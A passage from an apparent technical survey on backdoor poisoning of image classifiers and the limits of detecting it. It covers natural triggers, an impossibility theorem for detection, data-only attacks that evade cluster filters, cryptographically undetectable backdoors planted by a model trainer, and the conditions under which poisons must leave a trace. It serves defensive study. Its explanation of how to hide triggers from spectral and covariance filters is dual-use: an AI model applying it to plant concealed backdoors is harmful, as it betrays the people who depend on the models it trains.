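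Some triggers work on models trained without poisoned data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made networks more likely to classify them as deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. In one example, the pattern covers 6% of the input.

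For the "deer" group, this means a filter may find a real direction of excess variance but be wrong about its cause. Deer with large antlers and trucks with an odd pixel are both small groups whose shared feature strongly predicts the label. Feature statistics alone don't reveal which group an attacker planted. A person looking at the images could immediately tell trucks from deer, but would have more trouble with the cats in hats.

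Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove an impossibility theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their detector only has to decide whether a data set contains poison, and it may be given the exact distribution of clean data. If the set of possible examples is infinite, then for every such detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even when the clean and poisoned distributions are required to differ by almost as much as two distributions can.

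For example, suppose the clean data is spread evenly over an enormous set of images, and the attacker draws poisons from a small, secret part of that set. The two distributions differ greatly, but every poison could also have appeared in the clean data. Until images start to repeat, the poisoned sample looks just like a clean one. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, the theorem's minimum sample size has about 3,700 digits.

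The theorem covers every possible distribution, including ones that look nothing like photographs, so it doesn't rule out a good detector for photographs, as Pichler and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also has an exception for detectors that know the clean distribution, which can succeed if no poisoned example could occur as a clean one. A truck labelled "deer" would almost never occur in clean data, but the user doesn't know the distribution of correctly labelled deer and has to estimate it from the suspect data.

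### Attackers who only edit the data

Natural triggers show that the difference between a poisoned and a clean example can depend on how poison is defined. Qi and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether an artificial trigger has to leave a separate cluster. Earlier attacks had removed the separation, but most assumed that the attacker controlled the training process and could train the model to hide it.

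Qi and colleagues found that an attacker can suppress the separation by editing only the data, without controlling the training process. The attack success rate stays high, and accuracy on clean images stays nearly the same. Separation is therefore common but not required for a backdoor to work.

The finding covers only particular filters and networks, though, so it doesn't show that the poisons left no trace. SPECTRE later stopped both attacks on CIFAR-10 using features from a larger network. The counterexamples refute the claim that every working backdoor is separable in every network, but they leave open whether a user who can choose the network and the layer could always find some trace.

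### Attackers who train the model

An attacker who trains the model can hide a backdoor much more effectively. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly.

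"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two kinds of undetectability. In the first, a user who can only query the model has no efficient way to find any input on which it differs from a model without the backdoor. This holds for any classifier, and the proof relies on digital signatures, which are easy to verify but infeasible to forge without the secret key. In the second, the user can inspect all the weights and the training data and still can't efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor. That proof covers only certain networks with one hidden layer and random, fixed first-layer weights.

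For these one-hidden-layer networks, the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The training data therefore contain no poisoned examples for a filter to remove.

A spectral test of the weights fails as well. In one of the constructions, the tampered weights look Gaussian in every direction except a secret one, along which they gather in thin, evenly spaced layers. With enough samples, the layers are detectable in principle, but any efficient way to find them would also solve integer lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard and have used as the basis for encryption schemes.

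The truck attacker has no comparable method. The user trains the network from random weights that the attacker neither chose nor knows, and the backdoor exists only if the network learns the trigger during training. Training is an efficient algorithm that uses no secret key, so any pattern the network learns from the poisons is one that an efficient algorithm can find in the labelled data. An attacker who only edits data therefore cannot make the trigger impossible for every efficient algorithm to find.

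A covariance filter may still fail, because training uses the images and labels of all ten classes, while the filter uses only the means and covariances of one class at one layer. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the spectral defences suggest data poisoning would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectability, but they don't prove it.

A user who saves time by computing features with a downloaded network has to trust whoever trained that network, as well as filter the data.

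### Assumptions that would make a trace necessary

**A simple last layer trained on average error.** The formulas that Seddik and Seddik derived for their two-class model imply a trace that the paper doesn't discuss. Let π be the share of one class that the attacker marks with the trigger and relabels, where the two classes are equally common. Let A be the length of the trigger after whitening with the clean covariance, and assume that it is perpendicular to the difference between the class means. When poisons are rare, the success of the attack depends on π and A only through one product:

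- For a linear classifier, the product is πA².
- For a unit that has learned to respond to the square of the trigger's strength, it is πA⁴.

Among the examples with the target label, the poisons add almost exactly πA² times the clean variance along the trigger. A linear classifier can therefore learn a backdoor of a given strength only if the poisons add a fixed amount of variance, however rare they are.

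For the quadratic unit, the variance that poisons add to the inputs shrinks in proportion to √π as poisons get rarer. But the unit works with the squared coordinate, which has a variance of 2 in clean data, and the poisons shift its average by A². They therefore add πA⁴/2 times its clean variance, which stays fixed as poisons get rarer. The table applies the rare-poison formulas to a classifier that is 93% accurate on clean data and an attack that succeeds 90% of the time. It gives added variances as multiples of the clean variance.

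| Share of poisons | Model | Trigger length A needed | Variance added to the inputs | Variance added to the feature the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Linear | 25 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1% | Quadratic unit | 6.0 | 0.35 | 6.3 |
| 0.01% | Linear | 251 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.01% | Quadratic unit | 19 | 0.035 | 6.3 |

This is a calculable case of the amplification that Tran and colleagues describe. It also gives a possible reason why their filter found too little signal in raw pixels but plenty in learned features. The amplification comes from the training objective, because least squares gives weight to a feature only if that reduces the average error, and rare examples hardly affect the average unless they lie far out along that feature.

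The assumption is strong. The model has a single unit with an unbounded response, a feature direction fixed in advance, and unlimited Gaussian data. Seddik and Seddik checked the formulas on Gaussian samples with the means and covariances of three image collections, rather than on the images themselves. A large network can fit every training example individually, so it may learn a trigger that hardly affects the average error.

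Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study a related model in which the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. They keep the test-time trigger fixed and vary the trigger's strength in the training data. As the training trigger gets stronger, attack success rises and then falls, because a very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that they barely influence the model. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10.

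For the squared loss and a trigger along a principal axis, their formula places the peak at least about 1/√φ clean standard deviations away, where φ is the poisons' share of all the training data. At φ = 5%, that is 4.5 standard deviations, and the poisons add at least 1.6 times the clean variance to the target class. The most effective attack in this model is therefore easy to see after whitening. But an attacker can use a weaker trigger and accept a lower success rate, so some success is possible without the trace.

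The theories also agree on which direction makes a trigger of limited size most effective. Flynn and colleagues prove, for the squared loss, that it is the direction in which the clean data vary least. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) finds that it is the direction in which the density of the clean data falls off fastest. If the clean data lie entirely in a subspace, the trigger can be arbitrarily small.

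Whitening amplifies these directions, although SPECTRE's projection may discard them before that step. These results concern the inputs to simple models, so whether a backdoor in a deep network leaves a separable trace still depends on how much training amplifies the trigger.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when a backdoor is possible. They define the memorization capacity of a family of models as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a model in the family can label arbitrarily while still classifying all real data correctly. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor can succeed under their definition. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* adds that if the capacity is at least k, an attacker can plant k different triggers at once.

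A model's spare capacity to learn a backdoor doesn't guarantee that the poisoned data will leave a separable trace. In one of Manoj and Blum's constructions, the clean data occupy only some of the available dimensions and the trigger uses another. The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, so their share can be arbitrarily small in a large enough training set. The model fits both the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly.

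If the model's sensitivity is limited, enough poisons can keep the training loss from reaching zero. For example, if a linear classifier has weights of length at most 1/γ and a trigger moves an input by at most γ, the trigger can change the score by at most 1. If every clean truck has to score −1 or less and every poisoned truck labelled "deer" has to score +1 or more, the trigger would have to change the score by at least 2, so no permitted classifier can fit both groups.

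A working backdoor must leave this trace, but the trace appears as training loss instead of a separate cluster, and it shows that something is wrong without identifying the poisoned images. The result also depends on both limits, which may not hold. A deep network can react sharply to a small change, and setting one pixel to an arbitrary colour isn't a small change by this measure.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than every natural feature that occurs equally often. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature improves the model's output on other examples that have it.

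Khaddaj and colleagues argue for this from the attack's success. A model trained without poisons rarely gives the attacker's chosen output on triggered inputs, while one trained on all the poisons does, so the output must rise steeply at some number of poisons in between. This doesn't show that the rise happens at the number where the method measures it, or that no natural feature produces a steeper one. They answer the second objection by saying that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better backdoor, so a defence would have no reason to flag the trigger first.

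Under this assumption, and if a linear approximation of the training process is accurate enough, they prove that the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. That problem is NP-hard in general, so they use a local search. In one test, a score calculated with knowledge of the poisons had an AUC of 0.98, but the search without that knowledge reached only 0.74. Estimating the strengths also required training 100,000 networks for each attack.

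One of their experiments violated the assumption. With 5% of all images poisoned, even a random half of the data contained enough poisons for the network to learn the trigger fully. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was practically zero, and the AUC of the score that used knowledge of the poisons fell to 0.61. The AUC rose to 0.99 when they trained on random 30% subsets of the data. They found the cause by plotting the output against the number of poisons, a check that requires knowing which images are poisoned.
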